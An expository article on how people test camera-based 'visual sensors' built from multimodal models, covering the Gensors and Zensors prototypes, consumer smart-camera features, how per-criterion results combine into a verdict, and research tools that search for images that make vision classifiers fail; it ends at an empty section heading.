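# Automatically generated edge cases for testing visual sensors

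## What is a visual sensor, and why do its users miss its failures?

A visual sensor combines a camera feed with a model that repeatedly answers a question about what the camera shows. The question can be clear-cut, such as whether a car door is open, or loose, such as whether a room is messy. Until recently, someone had to build and train a separate vision program for each question. Multimodal models, large models that take images and text as input and answer in text, have removed that step, so a person with no technical training can now make a sensor by writing a sentence.

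The same person then has to find out whether the sensor works, usually by trying it on whatever is in front of the camera. Some research tools therefore generate edge cases for the user to try, which are unusual but possible situations where a system may behave wrongly. *Gensors* (Liu, Fiannaca and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of this kind, and its worked example shows what a visual sensor does from start to finish.

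### From frame to alert

In the example, an invented parent, Emma, has a toddler who gets at her belongings. She points a webcam at the living room and types "tell me if toddler might damage something." The system turns her request into the question "Is the toddler likely to damage something valuable in this room?" and adds an instruction to answer yes or no with a brief explanation. The webcam takes one frame a second, and every three seconds the system sends the latest three frames and this prompt to a multimodal model. The prototype only displays the model's answer. In a commercial product, a yes would trigger an action such as a notification on Emma's phone.

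Gensors can also split a request into several narrow questions, which its makers call criteria, such as "Are there any objects placed precariously?" It then combines the results into an overall answer, the verdict. If a sensor has only one question, the answer to that question is the verdict.

### Who answers the question

People wanted sensors like this well before models could power them. A contact switch can tell a parent whether a door is open, but the parent wants to know whether the children are home from school. *Zensors* (Laput, Lasecki and colleagues, 2015) used human workers to answer such questions. The user fixed an old phone or tablet to a wall, circled part of the camera image and typed a question, such as how many glasses at a bar needed a refill. Three crowd workers, who are people paid a few cents for each small online task, answered the question for each snapshot, and the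 system took a vote. Meanwhile, it trained an ordinary image classifier on their answers. The classifier took over once its accuracy had stayed above a set level (the suggested figure is 95%) for several days. After that, workers answered only occasional batches, so that the system could catch changes such as the first snowfall in a car park.

This was slow and not cheap by present standards. A sensor that took a picture every ten minutes cost roughly $100 a month while people answered all the questions. But the alternative at the time was worse. Freelance programmers quoted an average of $3,044 and four and a half weeks to build a conventional bus detector.

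In 2015, Laput and colleagues deployed 16 sensors in a home kitchen, an office kitchenette, a food court and a car park, and labelled the images from seven of them by hand as a standard of comparison. Crowd workers' accuracy on those seven averaged 77.4% and reached 96.8% on the best one. They did well at counting parked cars and badly at judging how messy a countertop was. Six of the seven image classifiers came within 90% of the crowd's accuracy after training on half of the crowd's labels, although the team had expected these rather basic classifiers to be the weak part. The sensors that failed did so mostly because the question was subjective or left out context that its writer took for granted. These failures occurred even with people judging the images, so a better model may not fix them.

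*ProgramAlly* (Herskovitz, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was one intermediate step. It let blind users build their own camera filters, such as "find NUMBER on BUS", from ready-made detection models. A multimodal model replaces both the crowd and the trained classifier. It needs no labelled images from the user's home, accepts pictures as part of the instruction, and gives a reason with each answer. Liu and colleagues consider these reasons a large advantage for debugging. They are useful, but the same model generates the reason and the answer, so both can be wrong together.

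### What households can buy

Google's cameras show the change most clearly. Google's *Supported automation starters, conditions & actions* lists the older, fixed triggers, which are a person, a package, an animal, a vehicle, and a familiar or unfamiliar face. In May 2026 Google added triggers that users write themselves. According to Android Authority's *Google Home is supercharging what your smart cameras can do* (2026), people in the early-access programme can use almost any activity they can describe in a prompt to trigger a routine or a notification. 9to5Google's *Google Home can now use what cameras see as automation starters* gives some of Google's examples, including a car door left open and a raccoon near the trash bin. These user-written triggers are visual sensors in the full sense because the user supplies the question.

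With most other products on sale, the maker fixes the question, roughly "what is happening?", and the user reads the answer. Wyze introduced written descriptions of camera events in early 2025. Ring's version might report that a dog is tearing up paper towels on the rug, according to BGR's *Your Ring Camera Has An AI Description Feature (And It's Pretty Creepy)*. SwitchBot's outdoor camera summarises events and finds footage from simple prompts, as Mangalam (2026) reports in *SwitchBot's new outdoor security camera uses AI to describe activity*. Google also offers descriptions and searchable video, which require its Advanced subscription according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*. The subscription costs $20 a month, according to Techlicious. Ring has also begun testing alerts for "unusual" events. The system learns a household's routine and flags departures from it,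 according to T3's *Your Ring doorbell just got an AI upgrade*, so nobody in the house writes down what counts as unusual.

To set up one of Google's new triggers, users describe the event and choose the cameras that should look for it. Google sensibly advises them to describe only things that the camera can clearly see, but neither step tests the finished trigger. In *Google home gemini ai camera automations*, the small news site TechYes quotes Google as advising against the feature for "instant alerts, time-sensitive situations, or security and safety purposes". Emma's toddler sensor would arguably be all of those.

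### Two ways to be wrong

Kristi Buckley, a federal contractor in Houston, was at work when her Wyze camera sent an alert that the neighbour's house was on fire. When she played the video, she saw the red brake lights of the neighbour's car in the dark. Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?* (2026) collects several such stories, including one about a Ring camera on Long Island that reported a raccoon as a bear. These are detection errors, in which the model misreports what is in the scene. Buckley's wording could not have caused the error, because the camera was describing whatever it recorded and she had not written a question.

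In a specification gap, by contrast, the model follows the instruction, but the instruction omits or misstates what the user wants. Zensors provides a clear example, with people in place of the model. Laput and colleagues asked crowd workers whether there was food on a kitchen countertop. A candy jar always stood there, and the experimenters had assumed that nobody would call it food, but several workers did. They had seen the jar and answered the question reasonably as written. Once the team amended the question to exclude candy, the answers came out as expected. In Emma's story, the sensor correctly treats a stack of laundry as something that the toddler might damage, but Emma doesn't mind if he plays with it.

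A specification gap can be fixed by asking a better question. A detection error may require a different camera angle, more light, an example image or a better model, and sometimes the user has to give up on that question altogether. The two can be hard to tell apart. Emma's sensor also misses a wedding photo that her son often reaches for. She can't tell from a bare "no" whether the model failed to detect the photo, or detected it but had no information that it mattered more than the lamp beside it.

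A failure mode is a kind of failure that repeats across many situations, so it deserves more attention than a single mistake that may never recur. Buckley's false fire kept coming back, which suggests a failure mode, perhaps "red light in darkness reported as flames". A long reflection in her window produced a tornado warning, and the same article mentions reflections that cameras misidentified as a possible intruder, so misreading reflections in glass seems to be another. A user could look for failure modes in advance by running a stress test, which is a deliberate trial of the system on edge cases. For example, one person could press the car's brake pedal after dark while another watches the phone.

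Buckley had no particular reason to think of that, so the fire alert was an unanticipated failure, meaning one that the person responsible for the system had not thought to test for. Whether a failure is unanticipated depends on who that person is. On its help page for triggers, Google warns that lighting, camera position and weather can all affect what its cameras detect, so the company anticipates failures at night and in rain. A customer who sets up a sensor on a bright afternoon may not, despite the published warning. A tool can therefore be useful to a household without discovering anything new to researchers, and a count of unanticipated failures means little unless we know who failed to anticipate them.

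### Forty minutes at home

Before building Gensors, Liu and colleagues ran a formative study, a small exploratory study meant to inform a design. They recruited six professional designers, aged 29 to 42, from a large technology company. The designers first spent five minutes listing sensors they would want in their own lives, and came up with 47. Some were reminders, such as when they last watered the plants, and some kept a running total, such as how much time the family spends together. Others were urgent, such as alerts that the landlord is at the door or the pork chop is burning. One was an alert for "something I have never seen before".

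Each designer then spent 40 minutes at home building one or two sensors with a laptop camera and a plain text box for the prompt, and afterwards all six discussed how it had gone. They usually improved a sensor by adding a criterion to the prompt. One participant asked whether his plant needed fertilizer and got the vague reply that the plants looked healthy. He added an instruction to look for yellowing and discoloration, and the explanations became more relevant.

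This worked until the prompts grew long. When one prompt contained several criteria and clauses, the model did not follow all of them or explicitly check each one, and the participants no longer knew which part to change. This could hide failures, because a single yes or no doesn't show whether the model skipped a clause or checked it and found it satisfied. The sensor therefore seems to work until a skipped clause would have changed the answer.

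Some participants had trouble earlier, in working out what they wanted. A man who built a sensor to catch himself eating unhealthy snacks struggled to define which snacks he considered unhealthy. Another participant wanted to know when his living room was messy, and he owned a throw blanket with a pizza design. He wrote into the prompt that the blanket did not count as mess and reworded the clause several ways, but the sensor kept labelling the couch as messy. He had stated what he wanted, so a specification gap can't fully explain the failure. The model may have classified the printed pizza as food, or it may have recognised a blanket but not applied the clause about it.

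The owner of the pizza blanket said that he had "tunnel vision" in his tests, because he was only adding and removing nearby objects on the couch and the coffee table. He found it hard to imagine how the room might realistically change over time. Two of the six participants expressed doubts about how their sensors would perform in the future.

Running the sensor for longer does not help much with this. At Emma's setting of one run every three seconds, the sensor produces 200 answers in ten minutes. If nothing in the room moves, all of them are about the same scene, but a user can easily mistake them for 200 separate tests.

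The study involved only six designers from one company, and the phrase "tunnel vision" comes from one man, so it shows that the difficulty exists but not how common it is. One might guess that an ordinary household would do no better, since imagining how other people will use things is part of a designer's job. The complaint about ignored criteria may be out of date, because the study predates the paper's publication in March 2025 and newer models may follow long prompts more faithfully. I don't expect newer models to fix the tunnel vision, which had to do with what was lying around in a living room.

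A longer trial would have brought in some of the missing scenes by itself, such as nightfall, visitors and a Christmas tree. Buckley learnt about the brake lights that way, when an alert arrived and she opened the video. But when a sensor misses an event it was meant to catch, it sends no alert, so its owner has no video to open.

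## How does Gensors generate edge cases for a sensor?

A sensor's owner usually has to think of an event and stage it to find out whether the sensor would miss it. Gensors suggests events to stage. It suggests them for one criterion at a time, so the list of criteria determines which edge cases the user sees.

### Splitting the question

Gensors runs each criterion as a separate small prompt. Users can write criteria themselves, have the system generate them, or derive them from pictures.

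To write a criterion, the user types a question, and Gensors adds a short title. In a worked example by Liu and colleagues, a parent named Emma notices an open water bottle on the coffee table and adds a criterion called "Open Liquids".

Emma can also press "Generate criteria". A model then uses her request and the current camera view to write four criteria that a person might use to judge the room. Emma's include "Delicate Surfaces", "Sentimental Objects" and "Fragile Objects". Liu and colleagues limited the number to four so that users would not feel overwhelmed and would still think about their own needs. Another click produces four more that aren't already on the list. "Sentimental Objects" might cover the wedding photo that Emma's first sensor missed, but the model still has to infer which objects she is sentimental about.

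The third route, Examples-Diff, is for people who can see a difference but struggle to describe it. Emma does not want her son to tear up her books, but she finds it hard to say how they differ from his. She shows both kinds to the webcam, then picks frames from the sensor's history and sorts them into two groups. The model first reasons about how the groups differ, then proposes criteria missing from her list. In its output, adult books are less likely to have large pictures on the cover and often have paper dust jackets. In another example from Liu and colleagues, the two groups show objects within and out of a toddler's reach, and the model identifies a chair near the counter that a child could climb.

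The user reads this reasoning and decides which criteria to keep. Some caution is sensible because the model was given only the pictures in the two groups. For example, a picture book with a dust jacket would be an edge case for Emma's new criterion.

Users can attach explanatory text or example images to any criterion. For instance, when Emma's sensor keeps missing precariously placed objects, she adds pictures of things standing on ledges.

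### From criteria to a verdict

At each run, Gensors sends the latest frames to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast Google model, and checks all active criteria in parallel. Each check returns a brief description and a pass or fail, which appears on screen as a green or red label. A "yes" can be a pass or a fail depending on the question, so if the question is whether any objects are placed precariously, a yes is a fail. One sample answer describes a vacuum cleaner leaning against a wall and a gaming controller on the edge of the TV stand.

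Because each criterion is checked separately, rewording one does not change the answers to the others. This addresses the trouble designers had with long prompts in the formative study.

Gensors then passes the collected answers to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a slower model with stronger reasoning, which returns a true-or-false verdict and an explanation. Liu and colleagues describe Pro as working from Flash's answers. If no criterion asks about the wedding photo and no answer mentions it, the photo can't affect the verdict.

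Users can replace Pro's judgement with a fixed Boolean rule. The verdict is then positive if every criterion passes (AND) or if at least one does (OR).

The two models also run at different temperatures, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output. Flash runs at 0, which minimizes randomness. Pro runs at 0.8, which Liu and colleagues chose to encourage creativity. That makes sense for inventing criteria, but Pro also runs at 0.8 when it gives the verdict, where creativity is of doubtful value. The same eight answers could lead to different verdicts on different runs, which may add to flickering, where a sensor's answer changes although the scene has hardly changed.

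According to Google Cloud, the last versions of both models were retired on 24 September 2025. Users can select other models in a sensor's settings, and Liu and colleagues expect the design to outlast the models they used. That is plausible for the division into criteria and tests, but a user would have to rerun any particular test to learn whether a newer model still fails it.

### Two tests for each criterion

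Gensors automatically writes two suggested tests for each criterion, and the user can ask for more. Liu and colleagues instruct the model to first reason about what could make the criterion hard to assess in situations the user might encounter, and then to generate "test cases that are practical for users to try and test".

The first part probably steers the model away from obvious tests. For a criterion about choking hazards, the obvious test is a coin on the floor. One of Gensors' suggestions was to hide part of the coin behind a larger object, which is harder for the model and closer to how coins turn up in a living room. Liu and colleagues report no comparison with a version that skips the first part, so its contribution is unconfirmed.

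Gensors outputs only text and does not create a test image or alter the camera feed. The user puts the coin on the floor, covers part of it, waits for the next run and reads the result. This is useful because the test uses the real camera in the real room, with any glare and clutter, and because the user knows the right answer, having just partly covered the coin.

It also limits what people can test. Covering a coin takes seconds, but one designer in the formative study wanted a sensor for leaks at a water heater, and a realistic test of that involves pouring water on the floor. Testing a toddler sensor by letting a child climb towards a knife would be too dangerous. The instruction to keep tests practical sensibly discourages such suggestions, but people often want a sensor because the event it detects is dangerous. A doll could stand in for the child, or clear plastic for the water, but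 a pass would show only that the sensor recognises dolls or plastic.

Earlier in development, Liu and colleagues generated tests for the whole task instead of for each criterion. In informal pilot trials, these suggestions were often too generic and had little to do with the user's criteria. They give the example of a suggestion to test under various lighting conditions, which would apply to almost any camera. If the verdict changes when the lamp goes off, any of the criteria might be responsible, so the user has little to act on. A suggestion to stack objects of similar colour belongs to a criterion about counting objects, and the result shows up on that criterion's label.

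Generic advice can still be right. A test after nightfall might have caught the error behind Kristi Buckley's fire alert. A tool could give every sensor the same short list of general tests (lamp off, sun on the lens, camera knocked sideways) and use the model to generate the specific ones. Liu and colleagues found that tests for single criteria were easier to act on, but they report no figures from their pilot on which kind finds more failures.

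### From suggestion to revised wording

In the following illustrative run, the rule about four objects and the suggested test come from two participants in the 12-person study of Gensors, but the notebooks, the question and the model's answers are invented.

A woman who works from home wants a reminder when her desk gets cluttered. One criterion, "Object Count", is the question "Are there too many objects on the desk?" With eight objects on the desk, it still passes because nobody has told the model how many is too many. She finds this specification gap just by looking at her desk, and adds "More than 4 objects is clutter". The criterion then fails, as she wants.

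She then opens the suggested tests. One is to stack objects of similar colour to see whether the model can tell them apart. She clears the desk except for a keyboard and a mug, and adds a pile of four black notebooks. That makes six objects, so the criterion should fail. It passes, and the explanation lists a keyboard, a mug and a black notebook.

Before rewording anything, she has to decide whether a neat pile counts as one object. If it does, the desk holds three objects and the model's answer was correct. She should still add "Count a neat pile as one object", because the model may count the four spines separately on another day. If every notebook counts, the model has made a detection error, which she can investigate by spreading the notebooks out. If the model then counts six objects, it can count notebooks, and the pile caused the error.

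If every notebook does count, she can add "Count each item in a pile separately". This may help if the spines are visible and the model has merged the notebooks into one object. If the camera points straight down and only the top notebook is visible, no wording will help, and she needs to move the camera or ask about something visible, such as "Are there any piles on the desk?"

She should also test whichever wording she chooses on the nearly bare desk and the desk with eight objects, because a stricter instruction about piles might make the model count each key on the keyboard.

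### Suggestions from general knowledge

The model that writes the tests uses the criterion and general knowledge about what makes scenes hard to judge. Liu and colleagues do not name this model or describe giving it the sensor's earlier answers. If a sensor often reports a white mug as crumpled paper, the user can find those errors in the sensor's history, but the model would have to generate the white mug case on its own. If neither the model nor the user comes up with that case, the tests will miss the weakness.

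There is little good evidence that models know their own weaknesses well enough to reveal them when given the right instruction. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that language models were not consistently better at predicting whether their own answers were correct than whether other models' answers were. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models from three families estimated their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. All of them were overconfident, though most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

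Both of those results concern text. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) is more relevant to cameras because it tests how well models predict their own accuracy on visual skills. Even after the models saw 15 of their earlier answers, each marked right or wrong, their predictions were off by about 12 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the best possible estimate from the same answers. When the models saw the number of correct answers but predicted a different accuracy, 89% of those predictions were too high. A model with this tendency may consider a criterion easy even when its earlier answers suggest otherwise.

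The same experiments suggest a remedy. When the researchers gave each of the 26 models another model's record and presented it as the model's own, every model's predictions moved towards that record. Models therefore make some use of evidence about failures, even if poorly, and Gensors could supply such evidence from the history it already keeps.

General knowledge can still help find real weaknesses, because different models tend to fail in similar ways. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models share a small set of recurring failure modes. From the input alone, without seeing the model's answer, a classifier placed the correct failure category among its top two guesses out of 12 in 73–78% of cases. This is encouraging for Gensors, since hidden or similar-looking objects probably cause errors in many models. However, the classifier had learned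 from labelled examples, whereas Gensors relies on what its model learned in training.

*VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) suggests what such guesses miss. Its developers listed 13 suspected weaknesses of a small vision model, partly from an analysis of its errors. A second model, the "teacher", then revised the list as it observed the small model's answers. It rewrote all 13 descriptions and replaced all the test templates. It also raised two weaknesses to the highest severity, including difficulty reading digits and dense numbers, and in effect dropped a suspected weakness in geometry and multi-step mathematics because the evidence did not support it. Most of the guesses pointed to something worth testing, but they were too broad, and only the answers revealed the specific confusions. The developers also started with more information than Gensors has, since they had already examined some failures.

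Asking for more suggestions may not fill the gap. In *From What to How* (2026), a language model that wrote software tests from a list of requirements frequently produced near-duplicates. It tested the statuses "confirmed" and "cancelled" but consistently overlooked "pending". Software tests differ from rearranging a desk, but a user who requests ten tests for "Object Count" may likewise get several versions of the stacked notebooks. Liu and colleagues say that newly generated criteria will differ from the existing ones, but they don't say this about tests.

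In Gensors, the user has to connect failures to new tests. After the notebook trial, the woman with the cluttered desk can add a clause about piles to her criterion and request new suggestions. Other tools automate this step through feedback-guided generation, which chooses new test cases based on how the model answered earlier ones. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions about images. *Meta-Sensors* (Liu, Terry and colleagues, 2025), a related paper from the makers of Gensors, outlines sensors that observe their surroundings, suggest useful events to watch for and adjust themselves.

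Feedback would not help with a criterion that nobody has added. If Emma's list doesn't mention electrical outlets, Gensors has no outlet criterion to suggest tests for. She would have to think of outlets herself, or press "Generate criteria" and hope they come up.

### Good criteria, bad verdict

Testing each criterion separately also leaves out the step that combines them. Suppose a toddler sensor has eight criteria and uses the AND rule, so the room counts as safe only if all eight pass. If each criterion wrongly fails in 2% of safe scenes, independently of the others, all eight pass in 0.98⁸, or about 85%, of safe scenes. The verdict is wrong in the other 15%.

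False alarms would become more common as a user added generated criteria in batches of four. The verdict is wrong in 7.8% of safe scenes with four criteria and in 21.5% with twelve. To keep the false alarm rate at 2% with eight criteria, each one could wrongly fail in only about 0.25% of safe scenes.

The same calculation applies when doctors combine medical tests. In *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, Böttcher and Felder (2025) consider diagnosing a disease if any test is positive. The combined specificity, or the proportion of healthy people correctly cleared, is then the product of the individual tests' specificities, just as the 0.98s are multiplied here. Böttcher and Felder assume that the tests err independently, but acknowledge that real results may be correlated.

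Criteria that share a camera very likely make correlated errors, since one blurred frame can affect several at once. If each of the eight criteria fails on 2% of safe scenes, the verdict would be wrong in 2% of safe scenes if they all failed on the same ones, and in 16% if no two did. It can't be wrong more often than that, because the combined false-alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the separate rates, as *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* explains for two tests. The 15% figure is therefore close to the worst case, and a real sensor with these error rates would probably do somewhat better.

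In return, the AND rule misses a hazard only if every criterion misses it. If two criteria each catch a particular hazard 80% of the time, again independently, at least one of them catches it 96% of the time. This trade-off may suit a parent who would rather have false alarms than missed dangers.

With the OR rule, the sensor gives a positive verdict if any one criterion passes. If a room has an uncovered outlet and no other hazard, the outlet criterion correctly fails and the other seven correctly pass, so the sensor judges the room safe. Testing the criteria separately would never expose this problem, because all eight answers are correct. The sensor would report the outlet only if the other seven criteria all failed wrongly. At 2% each, the chance of that is 0.02⁷, or roughly one in a trillion.

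A parent could easily choose this setting by mistake, because "any one is enough" sounds right for hazards. The rule in Gensors counts passes, and the setting would be right if it counted failures instead.

The AND rule can go wrong in a similar way even when every answer is correct. In one of Liu and colleagues' sample runs, the criterion "Delicate Surfaces" is about whether anything could be scratched or dented, and the model correctly answers that the table and the hardwood floor could be. If that answer counts as a fail, the AND rule will always classify a room with that floor as unsafe.

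Letting Gemini 1.5 Pro weigh the answers avoids both of these rigid rules. Liu and colleagues report from informal testing that it considers all the criteria and uses common sense to prioritise them. It could in principle disregard the floor and treat the outlet as decisive, but in one sample verdict the first danger it lists is that a toddler could scratch the hardwood floor. Pro can also overrule Flash on a hazard that Flash reported correctly, and testing that criterion alone would not reveal this.

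Users can catch many of these faults by also testing the whole sensor. With eight criteria, they could try one safe scene, which would expose the problem with the floor, and eight scenes with a single hazard each, the first of which would expose the OR rule. Occasional false alarms take more scenes to find, but they are easier to spot in the sensor's overall verdict than in any one criterion. In the example with eight criteria, ten different safe scenes have about an 80% chance of producing at least one false alarm under the AND rule, compared with 18% for a single criterion.

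Much of this needs no extra staging, because a user who hides a coin to test one criterion can read the verdict at the same time. Gensors lets users switch off the other criteria while they debug one, so anyone who has done this needs to switch them back on before reading the verdict.

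## How do other tools find images that break a vision model?

Feedback-guided generation chooses the next test after a failure, a step that Gensors leaves to the user. If a desk sensor counts a pile of four black notebooks as one object, good follow-up tests would show four notebooks of different colours, or four black ones spread out, because the results would narrow down the cause.

To find a vision model's failures without having a person stage scenes, a program needs images and the correct answer for each. The images can come from a collection of photographs, a simulator or an image generator. If a recorded answer is wrong, the program will count the model's correct response as a failure and search for similar images.

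The program also has to divide its tests between known failures and new ones. If it only varies the notebook pile, it will collect dozens of errors about notebooks but miss other errors, such as the sensor mistaking a white mug for crumpled paper. But most of its tests will be on scenes that the model handles easily if it ignores its earlier errors.

### Photographs near earlier failures

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdaVision, a tool that searches existing photographs and relies on a person to judge the results. At the time, developers mostly tested vision models on fixed sets of images.

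The user gives AdaVision a model to test and a topic, such as "stop sign". AdaVision searches LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web images with captions, using CLIP, a model that turns images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture and a fitting description get similar embeddings, so AdaVision fetches the images whose embeddings are closest to that of "stop sign". It then runs the model being tested on them and shows the results. The user marks a few as passed, failed or off-topic.

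In the next round, AdaVision picks up to three of the on-topic images, preferring failures, and blends their embeddings into one. It mixes the result with the topic's embedding in a random proportion and searches for photographs near that point. If the model missed a snow-covered stop sign, the next batch will probably contain more signs in snow. A small classifier, trained on the user's marks in under a second, moves likely failures to the top of the page. The user can also rename the topic once a pattern emerges, for example to "stop sign covered in snow".

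A second loop proposes new topics. It prompts the language model GPT-3 for conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see, or for unusual varieties of stop sign. It then combines the answers with the user's most failure-prone topics in a new prompt, so that further suggestions resemble those topics. The user decides which suggestions to explore.

Gao and colleagues compared AdaVision with Domino, a program that groups a classifier's errors on an existing test set and captions each group without human help. They took 30 topics from each tool, covering six categories such as bananas, brooms and candles. After discarding captions that made no sense, such as "a photo of setup by banana", they checked 50 new photographs per topic. ViT-H/14, a large image classifier, failed on 28.5% of the photographs for AdaVision's topics. It failed on 7.3% or 8.6% for Domino's topics, depending on how Domino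 wrote the captions, and on 1.3% for the plain category names. ResNet-50, a smaller and older classifier, failed on 56.9% of the photographs for AdaVision's topics, although AdaVision's users had been testing ViT-H/14.

The comparison somewhat favours AdaVision, because a person had spent up to 20 minutes on each category and the researchers kept the five topics with the most failures, while Domino ran without human help. But human involvement is useful. One Domino caption described a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom. It made sense as a description, yet ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of further photographs that matched it, so the caption had probably left out whatever caused the original errors. An AdaVision user who saw so few failures could revise the topic and try again. In a user study, people also found nearly twice as many failures with the adaptive features as without them.

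Developers can use the failures to repair a model. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H/14 (trained it a little further) on 600 images from the 30 topics, and its accuracy on new photographs of those topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, stayed at 88.4%, so the repair did not obviously harm its performance on other images. Fine-tuning on 600 ordinary pictures of the same objects raised accuracy to 82.5%, so about half of the gain did not depend on finding failures.

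A household can't retrain the model behind its camera, so the owner would have to turn a discovered failure into an extra clause or an example image. The fine-tuning results don't measure how well that works. Web photographs are also a poor match for a particular living room. CLIP's searches get worse as descriptions get more complex, especially when they include several relations between objects, so a search for "a toddler reaching past a lamp for a wedding photo" might return many images with toddlers and lamps in the wrong arrangement.

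### From one error to a description

An image generator can produce scenes that nobody has photographed. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) describes a way to use one to search for images that break a vision model, with very little human help.

The worked example starts with the label "fly". The image generator Imagen makes pictures from the prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and a classifier, ResNet-50, labels them. Since every picture should show a fly, any other label counts as an error unless it names a closely related category. The share of errors is the baseline failure rate.

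The program then groups the misclassified pictures, first by the wrong label and then by visual similarity. This step saves computation, and the method also works without it. A captioning model describes each group, for example as a fly in focus on a yellow flower with a green background. Each caption is a guess about what caused the errors, and the program tests it by generating new pictures from the caption and measuring how often the classifier fails on them. For a true label *y* and a caption *z*, the guess succeeds if

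P(error | *y*, *z*) > P(error | *y*).

A caption succeeds only if the classifier fails more often on flies that fit it than on flies in general. Finally, the program tries each sentence of a successful caption separately and drops adjectives to find a short description that still produces the errors, in this case "it is on a flower".

With those words in the prompt, the classifier mistook flies for bees in 0.72% of pictures, compared with 0.0014% at baseline. The mistake was still rare even on flowers, despite the 497-fold increase. The overall error rate rose from 0.48% to 4.11%. Wiles and colleagues repeated the comparison ten times, counting errors slightly differently, and a statistical test indicated that the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

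The method takes little human labour but a lot of computing. Someone writes captions for three sample pictures, once, to show the captioning model what to do. In the main examples, the researchers also chose by hand which confusion to pursue. The baseline for flies and bees alone required 1.4 million generated images.

Testing on all those images can still miss important failures, because the generator tends to draw typical examples. ResNet-50 failed on 8% of the flies in ImageNet's test photographs but only 0.48% of the generated ones. The program found that a green background made the classifier more likely to mistake a Persian cat for a snow leopard. Wiles and colleagues then tried cats walking in snow, which the program had not found, and the classifier made the same mistake five times as often.

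They also checked whether the failures occur in real photographs. For 36 further captions, they downloaded the first 100 Google Image Search results with and without the added words, and ran five copies of ResNet-50 on them. These are four of the 36, with the error rate before and after adding the words:

| Object and mistaken label | Words added | Generated images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
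| Robin as hummingbird | flying | 0.0032% → 7.35% | 1.10% → 10.31% |
| Jeep as snowplow | parked in the snow | 0.30% → 17.86% | 5.84% → 21.89% |
| Lighter as candle | with a flame | 5.37% → 41.67% | 0.65% → 2.63% |
| Envelope as ping-pong ball | white with a red dot | 1.04% → 75% | 0% → 0% |

The robin and jeep results carry over well to photographs. But 30 of the 36 captions, including the one about the envelope, produced none of the predicted errors in photographs, with or without the added words. Wiles and colleagues suggest that 100 photographs were too few. That is plausible for a snail on a grey road, which the classifier labelled a hermit crab in only 0.1% of generated images, but it can't explain the envelope result. At a rate of 75%, the classifier should have mislabelled most of the photographs. Perhaps the search engine returned ordinary envelopes without red dots, or the generated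 images showed round white things that a person wouldn't call envelopes either.

### Pictures that no longer match their labels

The second possibility is the main objection to testing on generated images. The program treats the prompt as an accurate description of the picture. If the picture doesn't match the prompt, the program may count a vision model's correct answer as a failure.

Wiles and colleagues estimate that their generator drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time for unambiguous prompts. Even this low rate matters, because a search for failures collects these images. If the classifier errs on 1% of the correctly drawn images and is marked wrong on every badly drawn one, about 2.4% of all images count as failures, and roughly 60% of those are the generator's mistakes. That share grows as the classifier improves.

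Comparing each caption with the baseline helps only if the generator is equally reliable for both, and unusual prompts tend to be harder to draw. In an example from Wiles and colleagues, the prompt described a salt shaker with a slice of lemon on its side, and the generator drew the lemon but left out the salt shaker. A classifier that reported a lemon would have been right, but the program would have recorded an error and counted it as evidence that lemons cause misclassification.

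The problem gets worse when a program steers the generator directly towards failures. For example, it could make a classifier mistake a cat for a tiger by giving the cat bolder stripes and a more orange coat, but with enough of these changes the picture shows a tiger. *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, AAAI-26) presents RiskyDiff, a method designed to stop before that point.

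RiskyDiff uses a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise over many steps. It adds three restraints to keep the cat a cat. The category name is part of the generator's input throughout. The generator also receives an image embedding that RiskyDiff samples from the range typical of real photographs in the category, after screening for embeddings likely to produce errors. And at each step, RiskyDiff adjusts the picture to increase a score:

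score = classifier's loss + *λ* × match between the picture and the category name.

The loss is high when the classifier gives the wrong answer. CLIP measures the match by comparing the embedding of the picture with that of the word "cat", and *λ* sets the weight of the match. Without the second term, the score would not penalize changing the cat into a tiger.

On ImageNet categories, ResNet-50 failed on 71.5% of RiskyDiff's pictures, compared with 65.1% and 12.5% for two earlier diffusion methods. Yu and colleagues report that RiskyDiff's pictures also stay closer to the intended category. Closeness to the category matters more than the error rate, because a method that drew tigers when asked for cats could reach a 100% error rate even if the model recognized every tiger.

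RiskyDiff reduces the problem but still relies on CLIP to determine what counts as a cat. If CLIP makes the same mistakes as the classifier, or gives a high match score to a picture that people would reject, the faulty test is accepted. The method also needs to calculate how small changes to a picture affect the classifier's loss. That requires access to the model's internals, which companies don't offer for the commercial models used in most home sensors.

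### Sentences that CLIP treats as the same

*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) describes MultiMon, a tool that automatically finds weaknesses in how CLIP handles language. MultiMon starts from an ordinary collection of sentences and picks out pairs that CLIP gives nearly the same embedding although they mean different things, such as "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books". It doesn't need labelled answers, because treating the two sentences as equivalent is itself the mistake.

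A language model then reads many such pairs and describes the patterns they share, for instance that CLIP ignores words for quantity. It then writes new pairs that fit these patterns. Tong and colleagues found 14 such patterns in CLIP's text encoder, the part that processes words. The new pairs also caused errors in systems that make images from text. The search needs hardly any human labour, but someone still has to judge whether the resulting images match the sentences.

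MultiMon tests how a model encodes text, so it gives no error rate for cameras. The patterns MultiMon finds matter because AdaVision uses CLIP to find photographs and RiskyDiff uses it to check pictures. If CLIP barely distinguishes "few" from "many", an AdaVision search for a desk with many objects may return nearly empty desks, which the user will have to mark as off-topic.

The same idea could work for a camera sensor. A program could look for pairs of frames that should get different verdicts but get the same one, such as a room with a covered outlet and the same room with the cover off. Someone would still have to specify which pairs should get different verdicts.

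### Combinations of conditions

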